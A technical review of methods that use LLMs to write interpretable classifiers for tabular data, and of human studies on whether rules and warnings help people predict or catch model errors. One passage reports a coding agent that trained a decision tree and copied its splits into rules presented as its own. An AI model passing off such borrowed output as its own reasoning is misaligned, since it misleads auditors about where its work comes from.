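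The LLM's background knowledge helps when there is less data. When Kumar and colleagues trained on 250 rows and replaced the names of features, classes and categories with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's average error over all eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Writing the rules one at a time also lowers error. With 1,200 rows and the same tools, the error was 22.4% when the LLM worked step by step and 24.8% when it had to write a complete classifier in one go.

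Another of their experiments shows that people can't tell where readable rules came from just by reading them. General-purpose coding agents had to write a short classifier by examining the data. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using the model Sol installed standard machine-learning software. In one of these it trained a decision tree and copied the splits into if-then rules. After Kumar and colleagues prohibited this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. Where the rules came from doesn't matter for predicting the classifier's output, since the code works the same way. But anyone who reads the rules to learn what the LLM knows about credit or disease may be mistaking the output of an ordinary tree learner for the LLM's expert knowledge.

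### Trees built from an LLM's conditions

LLMT, the system in *From Prompts to Trees*, produces a single decision tree with at most three or four levels. The LLM gets the names and types of the features but none of the data. It writes 10 or 15 simple conditions, such as "age ≥ 20", and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. Code then builds the tree from the top down. At each node, it starts with the conditions rated highest and picks the one that best separates the few labelled rows.

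Finally, the LLM reviews every path through the tree. If it assigns more than 70% confidence to a class other than the one at the end of the path, it replaces the label. This raised accuracy by about 8% on a diabetes dataset and 2% on a spam dataset. The finished tree is still exact, but a leaf's label may now contradict its labelled rows. An auditor who uses class counts to judge how certain a leaf's label is should therefore check whether the label came from the data or the LLM.

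With two labelled rows per class, LLMT classified 75.3% of cases correctly on average over eight datasets, compared with 70.1% for FeatLLM, 67.6% for logistic regression and 63.7% for a standard decision tree. On Iris, one of the eight, a tree that an LLM wrote without any labelled rows scored 94.6%, so the LLM's memory of the dataset may have raised LLMT's score there. The advantage also shrinks with more labelled data. On a dataset of nursery-school applications, LLMT beat logistic regression by 20 points with six labelled rows but scored 1.5 points lower with 48.

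### Rules that decide only part of the answer

Some systems use rules alongside an opaque model. *MoRE-LLM* (Koebler, Thon and Buettner, 2025) starts with a conventional classifier, usually a small neural network, and uses Anchors to extract rules that approximate it near individual cases. GPT-4 then edits or deletes the rules. For each case, a learned gate sets whether the rules or the original classifier has more influence. Training pushes the gate to use the rules as often as possible without making predictions much worse.

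On datasets about income, credit and diabetes, the rules covered 49–79% of the test cases, but the gate used them for only 12–41%. The opaque model decided the rest, including many cases that matched a rule. An auditor who finds a matching rule therefore can't tell from its text whether it determined the prediction. The program would also have to show whether the gate chose the rule or the opaque model. Koebler and colleagues recommend telling users when an explanation only approximates what the model did.

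GPT-4's edits also change what the rules mean. One rule, which approximated the network's behaviour, predicted diabetes for people with a glucose level above 126, an age above 41 and a body mass index above 35.3. GPT-4 changed the age to 45 and the index to 30, on the grounds that risk rises after 45 and that an index above 30 counts as obese. The new numbers will be more familiar to a doctor, but they come from general medical knowledge rather than from the network. The gate protects accuracy by ignoring rules that don't work well, which makes it harder to know when a rule applies.

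*LLM Meeting Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeLTa, a method that starts with a random forest. An LLM reads the rules of the forest's trees, but no data, and writes one new set of splits. A program groups cases by these splits and uses the groups to estimate a correction to the forest's prediction. Ye and colleagues considered using the LLM's splits as a separate tree, which an auditor could have read directly, but decided against it because it would lose the forest's predictive power. An auditor therefore needs the whole forest to work out any prediction, and the LLM's splits explain only the correction.

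In the comparison with two labelled rows per class, DeLTa averaged 61.7%, well below LLMT. This is weak evidence of DeLTa's usual performance, because Ye and colleagues designed it for full datasets.

In TabHGR+, the method presented in *Zero-Shot Tabular Learning via Hypergraph Reasoning with LLMs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a case's prediction depends partly on the other cases in the file. An LLM writes conditions for each class and further conditions that sort the rows into groups of similar cases, and code applies both. The method then moves each row's results towards the average of its groups. Suppose a patient doesn't meet a diabetes condition but belongs to one group of three in which the other two patients do. The group average is 2/3. If the method gives equal weight to the row's own result and the group average, the patient's value for that condition rises from 0 to 1/3 after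 one step. Removing the other two patients from the file would return it to 0, even with the same patient data and rules.

### When an LLM checks the conditions

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, have an LLM write ten yes-or-no features, and combine them by logistic regression. After each round, the LLM receives information about the classifier's errors and how useful each feature was, and proposes replacements for the weakest ones. One test used HELOC, a dataset on the risk that borrowers will default on loans secured by their homes. Three of the final features, with the size of their weights, were:

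| Feature | Weight (absolute) |
|---|---|
| Net fraction of revolving burden above 40 | 0.65 |
| Fewer than 15 satisfactory trades | 0.54 |
| At least 3 inquiries in the last 6 months and at most 25 trades in total | 0.13 |

("Trades" are credit accounts.) A credit officer can compare each of these with an applicant's file. But in this system an LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, also decides whether each feature applies to each applicant. If it wrongly marks a burden of 38 as above 40, the predicted odds of default change by a factor of exp(0.65), or about 1.9, and the visible formula doesn't show the mistake. Butler and colleagues warn about this and recommend validating the extraction step separately.

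The risk of error is avoidable for the credit data because all ten final features compare recorded numbers with fixed thresholds, which code can do without error. An LLM is more useful for the text datasets in the same study, where one feature is whether a news item contains sports terminology. Applying a table of measurement ranges also involves comparing numbers, so there is little reason to leave that to an LLM.

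The evolved features classified 69.0% of the credit cases correctly, compared with 50.7% when the same LLM judged each applicant directly. The direct approach labelled about 81% of applicants as at risk, although only half of them were. Anyone could find this failure by counting the predictions for each class, though Butler and colleagues present it as one that an interpretable classifier helps to expose.

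The study's conventional baseline was weak because it treated the numbers in each applicant's file as words, and it scored 62.3%. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, boosted stumps reached 69.4% on HELOC with 250 training rows and no LLM. The test cases differed, so the two results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest the LLM's features had no clear advantage in accuracy.

### How the papers measure interpretability

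| System | What the LLM writes | What else determines the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| FeatLLM | Ten conditions per class, 20 times | Learned weights and averaging |
| CLIPPER | One rule per round | A weight for each rule and a default score |
| LLMT | Simple conditions, and some leaf labels | The order of the conditions in the tree |
| MoRE-LLM | Edits to extracted rules | A gate and an opaque model |
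| DeLTa | One set of splits | A random forest and a learned correction |
| TabHGR+ | Conditions for classes and groups | The other rows in the file |
| Evolved features | Ten yes-or-no features | Learned weights and an LLM that checks the features |

Han and colleagues make the most modest claim, listing interpretability as a goal for future work. Butler and colleagues print all ten features with their weights and give an example explanation for a refused applicant. They add that establishing whether the explanation is legally valid would require further audits, including for fairness.

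The other papers mostly count nodes or rules. LLMT's trees have few nodes compared with those of similar methods. *From Prompts to Trees* also reports the trees' Gini impurity, which measures how well the conditions separate the classes, not whether people understand them. Koebler and colleagues report 8 to 15 rules, compared with 80 to 106 for a standard decision tree. This comparison favors their system because the tree's rules cover every case, while theirs leave most cases to an opaque model.

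For CLIPPER, the median number of rules was between 4.5 and 13.5, depending on the version and the amount of data. Kumar and colleagues consider this well within what people can inspect, but caution that the counts don't measure human effort, since one rule can contain several operations. The income rule above has four conditions, so ten rules like it would have 40. The counts also varied widely between runs, and one version produced from 1 to 74 rules with 2,000 training rows.

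None of the papers on FeatLLM, CLIPPER, LLMT, MoRE-LLM or evolved features reports a test in which people used the rules. Counts can show that one set of rules is shorter than another, but they can't show whether a loan officer could use either set to predict a decision or find a mistake.

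## Can people predict a classifier's output from its rules?

Forward simulation is the usual test of whether people can predict a classifier's answers from its rules. Nobody appears to have run this test on range tables. The closest experiments used decision trees, if-then rules and LLM-written class descriptions.

People's opinions of whether an explanation is clear may not reflect what they can do with it, although asking for opinions is easier than testing people. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had participants rate explanations from 1 to 7 and also predict a classifier's outputs. On tabular data, they found no clear link between ratings and accuracy. They estimated that an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points.

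### How a trial runs

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, used a typical format. On each trial, participants saw six properties of a wine or a mushroom, sometimes with an explanation of how the classifier worked. They predicted which of two classes the classifier would give before seeing its answer.

The prediction has to stay hidden so that people can't copy it. Many explanations also reveal the prediction. LIME's explanation of a case, for example, includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore showed explanations for one set of cases and tested people on another. In a test of LML-DAP, participants could see the range table but not the LLM's written reason for the test case, which would usually reveal the class.

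People can also score well by ignoring the explanation and guessing the true class. If a classifier of irises is right 95% of the time, a botanist who recognises every flower will predict 95% of its outputs without knowing anything about how it works. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. In a task with two classes, guessing the true class then scores only 50%. However, this method needs many errors, and a classifier with 95% accuracy has to process about 320 cases to produce 16.

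The test also needs a baseline. In Hase and Bansal's version, people studied 16 cases with the classifier's predictions and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the first 16 again, this time with explanations, and predicted the output for the new cases again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, although a second look at the same cases may also have helped.

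Even a perfect score doesn't mean that someone can judge the classifier, because correctly predicting a wrong answer also earns the point.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* describes the harder version, counterfactual simulation, in which people see a case with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered case. Rawshan and colleagues instead had people change one property themselves so that the classifier would give the other class.

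### Trees compared with weights

Rawshan and colleagues recruited 340 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They excluded another 300 who failed a short comprehension test, so the results describe only the roughly half who passed. Participants knew the classes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", which kept them from relying on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms or good wine. This makes the study a cleaner test of the explanations, but a mycologist auditing a real classifier would use that knowledge.

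The classifier was a small neural network. One group of participants saw a decision tree with two or three levels. Another saw a weight for each property and had to multiply each weight by the property's value and add up the results. A third group saw a mixture of the two. Both the tree and the weights only approximated the network, matching its answer on 90% of the cases in the test. Each participant completed 40 forward trials, some with the explanation on screen and others from memory.

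With the tree on screen, participants correctly predicted 78.7% of the network's answers about mushrooms and 74.8% of those about wine. From memory, they got 63.9% right on both, where guessing would score 50%. Applying the tree takes at most three comparisons, and anyone who did so without mistakes would have scored about 90%, which is 11 to 15 points higher than participants scored with the tree on screen.

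In earlier interviews by Rawshan and colleagues, 24 students tried to follow the branches from memory. Some forgot which property came next or recalled the wrong cut-off. One compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72. A range table would be harder to memorise than the branches, since even the one for Iris has 24 bounds. But auditors can normally keep the table in front of them, so the on-screen results are more relevant.

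Weights were easier to remember than trees. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to how well people predicted the output, perhaps because many people only kept track of which properties mattered most and in which direction. Neither type of explanation was better overall. From memory, people predicted the wine classifier better with weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). With the explanation on screen, they predicted the mushroom classifier better with the tree (78.7%) than with weights (65.6%). Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree worked better for mushrooms because the mushroom data contain fewer straight-line relationships and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

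People did worse in the counterfactual trials. With wine, those who had learned the weights changed the network's answer in 43.6% of trials, compared with 26.8% for those who had learned the tree. With mushrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly.

To find out why, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a reader who sometimes forgets things and trades accuracy against time. Its results are simulated, but its accuracy correlated with the participants' at 0.91 on forward trials and 0.72 on counterfactual trials. The simulations suggest that readers of the tree reused a change from an earlier trial about 43% of the time, and that this seldom worked.

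The simulations also suggest a fault in the explanation itself. Moving a property across one of the wine tree's cut-offs changed the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. So although the tree matched 90% of the network's answers, it put the boundaries in the wrong places. A range table with high replay agreement could mislead readers in the same way. They would predict the classifier's answers well for ordinary flowers but often misjudge how much wider a petal must be to change the answer.

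### Class rules from an LLM

*LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* (Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues) is the study that most resembles a test of range tables. "TSC" stands for time-series classification, in which each case is a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat recording. The LLM, GPT-5.1, received plots of three typical curves for each class and wrote short rules to distinguish the classes. The classifier, a conventional program that never saw the rules, had labelled the curves.

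The twenty participants were computer science graduate students or had similar training. Each saw only the typical curves for one dataset, and both the curves and the rules for another. They then predicted the classifier's label for ten new curves per dataset. Which dataset came with rules varied between groups, as did the order.

On average, participants matched the classifier on 78.4% of curves without the rules and 86.1% with them. Thirteen people did better with the rules, four did equally well and three did worse. A difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017), but Martí-Pérez and colleagues call the study exploratory because it was small. For each dataset, they tested only one of three sets of rules, the one an LLM could apply best. A set picked at random might have helped less.

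Most of the improvement came from the Chinatown dataset, where agreement rose from 79.8% to 93.0%. The main rule for this dataset was that the early part of the curve averages above about 0.1 in one class and below about 0.1 in the other. This is in effect a range table with one feature and no overlap between the classes.

On ECG200, a set of heart recordings, agreement rose only from 77.0% to 79.3%. The rules referred to several parts of the curve and used terms such as "often", "sharp" and "tends to". In interviews, participants complained that the rules were too vague for borderline curves. Yet the rules raised their average confidence from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

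Numeric ranges can leave readers as uncertain as vague words do. If petals from 4.5 to 4.9 cm fit both versicolor and virginica, a reader with a 4.8 cm petal can't tell from its length which class the classifier will predict, just as they couldn't if the rule said that virginica petals "tend to be" longer.

### LLMs in place of human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have an LLM play the reader. Martí-Pérez and colleagues did this as well, and their results show how misleading it can be:

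| Dataset | LLM, typical curves only | LLM, with rules | People, curves only | People, curves and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 70% | 97% | 79.8% | 93.0% |
| ECG200 | 70% | 67% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| UMD | 38% | 92% | 96% (earlier study) | not tested |

On the first two datasets, the LLM's results roughly show where rules help, but they exaggerate the benefit on Chinatown. On UMD, the results are misleading. The LLM seemed to rely heavily on the rules, but people in an earlier study had scored 96% just by looking at the curves, so rules could hardly have helped them.

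The size of the benefit also depends on which LLM makes the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had two LLMs predict how other models would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. The models' explanations raised the weaker LLM's accuracy by about 30 percentage points. They raised the stronger one's by about 15, because it could already predict many answers without them. The explanations also improved people's predictions in a test of 50 questions with seven altered versions each.

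In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suspected that LLM readers may barely use the explanations they are given. They had LLMs predict the outputs of text classifiers on test cases balanced so that always naming the true class would score 50%. On several datasets, LLMs that received only a task description and the class names scored above 70%, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually made little difference, except on tasks where the classes were easy to confuse.

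Hiding the class names to fix this causes another problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with neutral labels such as "Class_0", then compared several kinds of explanation. The best score went to a fake explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label, because the LLM could then classify the texts by itself.

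Even without species names, an LLM that reads in a range table for Iris that Class A has petals 1.0 to 1.9 cm long can recognise setosa and then rely on what it knows about irises. A high score by the LLM would therefore not show that the ranges are useful to people, most of whom lack that knowledge.

### Layout and length

The main evidence that tables are easy to read comes from *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011), which tested these formats on inexperienced users in a credit-scoring task. People preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them, according to a summary in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Other researchers have reached different conclusions. For example, people preferred trees in an older study of games.

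Unlike a range table, a decision table lists combinations of conditions, such as "income above $30,000 and no missed payments", with a class for each. In the standard form, every case matches exactly one combination, so the result doesn't show that people can use overlapping ranges. It may still support putting features in aligned columns.

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) tested a display that looks more like a range table. The display has one row per rule and one column per feature, and draws each interval as a shaded box over a small chart of the data. Ming and colleagues used it to show 20 rules that approximated a neural network's diabetes predictions. Nine people took part, six of them graduate students in computer science.

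Each participant received data on two patients and had to say what the network would most likely predict for each. All 18 answers were right, and in 17 cases the participant also named the correct rule. This is encouraging, but even if the 18 answers were independent, the true success rate could be as low as 81%. The study also didn't compare the rules with another format. RuleMatrix can show the network's prediction for any case a user enters, so anyone who used this function wouldn't have needed the rules. The rules were also applied in order, and the first match decided the class, so no patient could fit two classes.

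The participants had more trouble with rules written as text. In another task, they picked the text that matched a displayed rule, and two of the 18 answers were wrong. Both mistakes came from confusing "29 < x" with "x < 29". A range such as "3.0–4.9" avoids this mistake because it has no inequality sign.

Lage and colleagues measured which features of a rule set slow readers down. To exclude prior knowledge, they invented aliens with food preferences or medical symptoms. A rule might state that an alien wants vegetables or dairy when the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants had to recommend a meal or drug, check a recommendation, or decide whether a change in circumstances would affect it. Of 900 crowd workers, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

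These were the estimated effects on the time that a correct answer took:

| Change to the rules | Effect on time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds longer |
| One more item in each line's result | 1.6–2.4 seconds longer |
| One more newly defined concept | about 6 seconds longer |
| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out in the rules | 8–13 seconds longer |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 0.9–1.9 seconds longer, not significant |

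The effects of extra lines and extra items on response time were statistically significant in only one of the two settings, food or medicine. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first, so people probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a change in circumstances than to make a recommendation, and they got those questions wrong more often.

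These results partly favor range tables, because every row repeats the same features and repetition hindered readers little. They also suggest that comments should state intervals directly. Defining "large-petalled" and then using the term in several rows would probably slow readers more than writing "petals above 4.9 cm" each time.

The experiments don't cover tables as large as some that LML-DAP produces. The Wine table has 39 ranges, one for each of 13 features in each of three classes. A reader can rule out a class at the first feature that doesn't fit, but has to check all 13 to confirm a match. The longest rule sets in the alien experiments had ten lines, and the trees in the wine and mushroom study used at most three comparisons per case. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which people predicted a model's output less accurately when the explanation was longer.

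### When two classes fit, or none

People can read each row of a range table separately, as they can with the rules in a decision set, and this seems to help. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) compared decision sets with ordered rule lists. People using decision sets answered questions about the decision boundaries faster and more accurately, and described the classes better.

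But such rules can conflict. When Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) later used decision sets to explain opaque models, they explicitly aimed to avoid ambiguity, as well as to match the model and keep the rules readable. LML-DAP has no step for avoiding ambiguity. Its ranges describe where each class's values lie, so they overlap whenever the classes do.

One flower in the Iris dataset has sepals of 6.0 by 3.0 cm and petals of 4.8 by 1.8 cm. A reader of the printed table can rule out setosa, whose sepals are at most 5.8 cm long. But all four measurements fall within the ranges for both versicolor and virginica, and the reader has no rule for choosing between them.

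The averages in the table are also inconclusive. The flower's sepal length and petal length are closer to the versicolor averages, while its sepal width and petal width are closer to the virginica averages. A reader who combines all four distances will choose versicolor, because the total distance is 0.77 for versicolor and 0.98 for virginica, but a reader who notices that a petal width of 1.8 cm is the maximum of the versicolor range may choose virginica. Both approaches are reasonable, and readers can't tell from the table which of them, if either, will match the LLM's answer.

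Knowing more about irises wouldn't help much. This flower is a virginica, but the dataset also contains a versicolor with petals exactly the same size as this one's and sepals of 5.9 by 3.2 cm. In any case, the task is to predict the LLM's answer, which may depend on the rows its query retrieves.

Readers may also be unable to predict an output because no rule applies. In an example from Hase and Bansal, Anchors explained a film review classifier's positive prediction with a rule that relied on the word "bittersweet". In the altered version of the review, "teary" replaced that word, so the rule no longer applied. The classifier's prediction changed to negative, but readers could not tell this from the rule. Other explanation methods did little better on this review, and only seven of 13 answers were right. Readers face the same difficulty with a flower that lies outside every range in a table.

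Feature weights might have an advantage over rules because they always add up to an answer, while rules can leave a case undecided. In the same experiment, 32 undergraduates predicted a neural network's answers about film reviews or about people's incomes. On the income data, LIME's weights raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (margin of error ±8.8) from about 71%. Rules from Anchors raised it by 5.0 points (±8.6), so they may not have helped at all. These figures combine forward and counterfactual trials. The margins are too wide to establish that weights are better than rules, and the experiment had too few participants to show whether undecided cases explain any difference.

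Hase and Bansal required an answer for every case, so people had to guess when the rules gave none. This is the right approach for testing range tables, because if participants could skip cases that fit more than one class, the table would look better than it is. But if the test cases are a random sample, even forced guesses barely lower the score. In the printed Iris table, 132 of the 150 flowers fit one class and 18 fit two. Suppose the LLM follows the table for all 132 and chooses one of the two matching classes for the other 18. A reader who applies the table perfectly and guesses when two classes match would predict all 132 correctly and, on average, 9 of the 18. The reader would score about 94% overall, despite doing no better than chance on the 18 flowers that fit two classes.

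A test therefore needs extra cases from the overlap and a separate score for them. An overlap warning could raise that score, but only if it reports how often the LLM has named each species for flowers in the overlap. The number of versicolors and virginicas in the training data shows which species is more likely, not which one the LLM will name. If the LLM had answered "versicolor" for 30 of 40 test flowers in the overlap, a reader who always predicted versicolor there could expect to be right about 75% of the time.

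## Do rules and overlap warnings help people catch wrong predictions?

A person who knows a classifier's rule may still not know where the rule is wrong. Suppose a classifier separates versicolors from virginicas by petal width alone and labels a flower virginica if its petals are at least 1.5 cm wide. Anyone who reads this rule can predict every output. But the Iris data include 16 flowers with petals 1.5 or 1.6 cm wide, and 13 of them are versicolors. The reader can't tell from the rule that the classifier gets these 13 wrong.

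In Chen, Feng and colleagues' terms, the reader knows the model's boundary (1.5 cm) but not the true one (roughly 1.7 cm), and the model's errors fall between the two.

People can spot a wrong prediction without an explanation when they already know the right answer, as they do when recognising objects in photographs. When they don't know it, as in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, an explanation may still give them reason to doubt the prediction. For example, a loan officer may notice that a model relies on an irrelevant feature, or that its table lists higher incomes for defaulters than for people who repay.

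Chen, Feng and colleagues tested the role of such knowledge with 242 people, who predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each person saw a made-up model prediction and which of the two features had supposedly mattered more. People agreed with 54.3% of the predictions when they saw the features' real names and with 70.6% when the names were neutral ("feature A" and "feature B"), so people tend to accept predictions they can't judge.

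The explanation itself had a smaller effect. Seventy people believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. Their agreement with predictions that matched a person's education was 90.7% when the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% when it highlighted age. The experiment did not measure whether people were right.

### Readable models and unusual cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. The model added up points for either two or eight features, such as floor area. Some people saw this formula, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

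The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But for the three-bathroom flat, people who could see a formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole US, gave the same result.

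In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before they saw the model. This time, seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people in the earlier experiments had focused so much on the formula that they missed the unusual number of bathrooms, and that making their own estimates first made people look at the flat itself.

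The participants were members of the public estimating prices, so the results may not carry over to experts checking classes, such as botanists or loan officers. The results do show that the same explanation can make people better at predicting a model's output and worse at correcting its mistakes. The eight-feature formula also led to the worst price estimates in the first two experiments, which is a concern for tables with dozens of ranges.

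### Accepting right and wrong answers

If a model is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept its answers more often will improve their decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this favoured explanations in earlier studies. In one study of income prediction, people were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

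Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school entrance test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the model's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the model. Adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

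On the beer reviews and the test questions, explanations of the model's answer tended to help when the answer was right and to do harm when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out in overall accuracy, as in this invented example. Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 two-class cases. Without an explanation, people accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and make about 85 correct decisions. With an explanation, they accept 93% and 55%, and still make about 85 correct decisions, although they miss more of the model's errors.

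*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that clinicians can do worse both by following bad advice and by distrusting good advice. A test of appropriate reliance therefore has to report separately how often people reject wrong predictions and how often they reject correct ones.

An experiment on insulin doses comes closest to testing a table with mistaken bounds. In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), 45 people without diabetes imagined having it and used a computer's advice to choose a higher or lower dose than usual. Some of the computer's thresholds were wrong. For example, it advised a lower dose only if the person planned more than 20 minutes of exercise, when the correct threshold was 17. One group saw the rule behind each piece of advice, another saw similar past situations, and a third saw no explanation.

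After 18 practice cases with feedback, the participants judged 30 new ones. The advice was right two-thirds of the time. People followed it more often with either kind of explanation than without one, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The evidence that rules made people follow the advice more often is weak, because the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and was affected by leaving out one participant who had rarely followed the advice.

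In a separate experiment with 45 other people, though, those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor that decided the computer's advice, but not significantly better at predicting the advice. Someone can know that exercise matters without knowing that the threshold should be 17 minutes instead of 20. Similarly, a reader of the printed Iris table can't tell that versicolor's maximum petal length of 4.9 cm is wrong unless they already know that it should be 5.1 cm.

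### Rules compared with examples

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that forward simulation can be a poor substitute for error-spotting, although it is easier to test. They showed people photographs of meals and simulated an AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether the fat content exceeded a certain percentage. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised and was meant to resemble reasoning from rules.

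In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer with an explanation:

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Meal judged correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Meal judged correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust while predicting (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
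| Trust while judging (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The two explanations looked equally good in the prediction task, but when people judged the meals, they overruled the AI's mistakes much more often if they saw similar meals than if they saw ingredient lists. They still trusted the AI more with ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people accepted the AI's answer because checking the ingredients took more effort. In the prediction task, people couldn't avoid that effort because they had no answer to accept.

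Explanations raised people's average accuracy from 68% to 74% in this experiment, but anyone who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 75%.

These results might suggest showing auditors the labelled rows that LML-DAP retrieves next to its range table, but other experiments give less reason to prefer examples. In the insulin study, people followed the computer's advice about equally often with rules and with examples. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment in which examples did worse than rules. When the AI was confident but wrong, people relied on it more if they saw examples. Similar examples may help people spot a mistake when the difference is visible, as when an AI mistakes churros for sweet potato fries, but may not help when the examples are rows of numbers.

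### Trials with doctors

Medical trials have had mixed results on whether explanations help experts, who should be better able to use them than crowd workers because they know more about the task. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a trial with 76 dermatologists. Their average accuracy, with each class weighted equally, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

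*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes another trial, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the AI, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

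Both trials report average accuracy, which doesn't show how often the doctors caught the AI's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites a study that varied whether a computer's recommendations were correct. Clinicians were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they saw explanations. The review also warns of over-reliance when explanations are very reassuring or time is short.

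These trials show that explanations can help experts, but the melanoma and brain-scan trials used images. A doctor can compare a highlighted patch of skin with the rest of the picture, but must compare a range table with their own knowledge, which may not be in numerical form.

### Do warnings direct attention to the right cases?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a warning in their fourth experiment. The experiment included two flats with one bedroom and three bathrooms each, and the model overpriced both. About half of the 800 participants saw a red message above these flats about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

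People who saw the message corrected the model's prices more. When there was no message, people who could see the formula once again did worse than those who couldn't, but the formula made no significant difference when the message was shown. A warning can therefore make up for the distraction that a readable model causes.

This warning was close to ideal because it appeared only on the two flats that needed it and, unlike LML-DAP's comment on versicolor, named the features to check. A real system's warnings will also appear on many correct predictions and miss some wrong ones.

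Bansal and colleagues tested something closer to this. When the model's confidence in its judgement of a review was below a threshold, the screen also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. In both sets of reviews, this happened for half of the cases:

| Reviews | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, both sides highlighted | 18 | 7 |
| High confidence, one side highlighted | 24 | 1 |

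The flag covered seven of the model's eight errors. People agreed with the model less on the flagged reviews than when they saw only the words supporting its answer. Yet their accuracy was not significantly higher than when they saw just the model's answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have found it hard to notice the errors the model made with high confidence. They also suggest that doubting the model on flagged reviews may not have been enough, because people still had to work out the right answer.

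Overlap warnings make this last problem worse, because a flower in the overlap has measurements that fit both species. An expert who sees only those measurements may do no better than the model. The warning is more useful if it leads the expert to get more evidence, such as a photograph of the flower or, for a patient, another laboratory test.

In the Iris data, a warning based on the true ranges would mark 26 of the 150 flowers, including four of the six that the two-comparison decision tree misclassifies. The other 22 would be false alarms. The error rate would be 15% among the marked flowers and under 2% among the rest. An expert who checked only the marked flowers would review about a sixth of the data and find two-thirds of the errors.

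Frequent false alarms might teach people to ignore the warnings. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a paper on medical AI, summarises research in which trust in an automated system fell quickly after errors and recovered slowly. If the same applies to warnings, 22 false alarms out of 26 could do lasting damage to people's trust in them. People may also take a missing warning as a sign that the prediction is safe. Neither warning experiment described here measured these effects over time or put its warnings in a range table.

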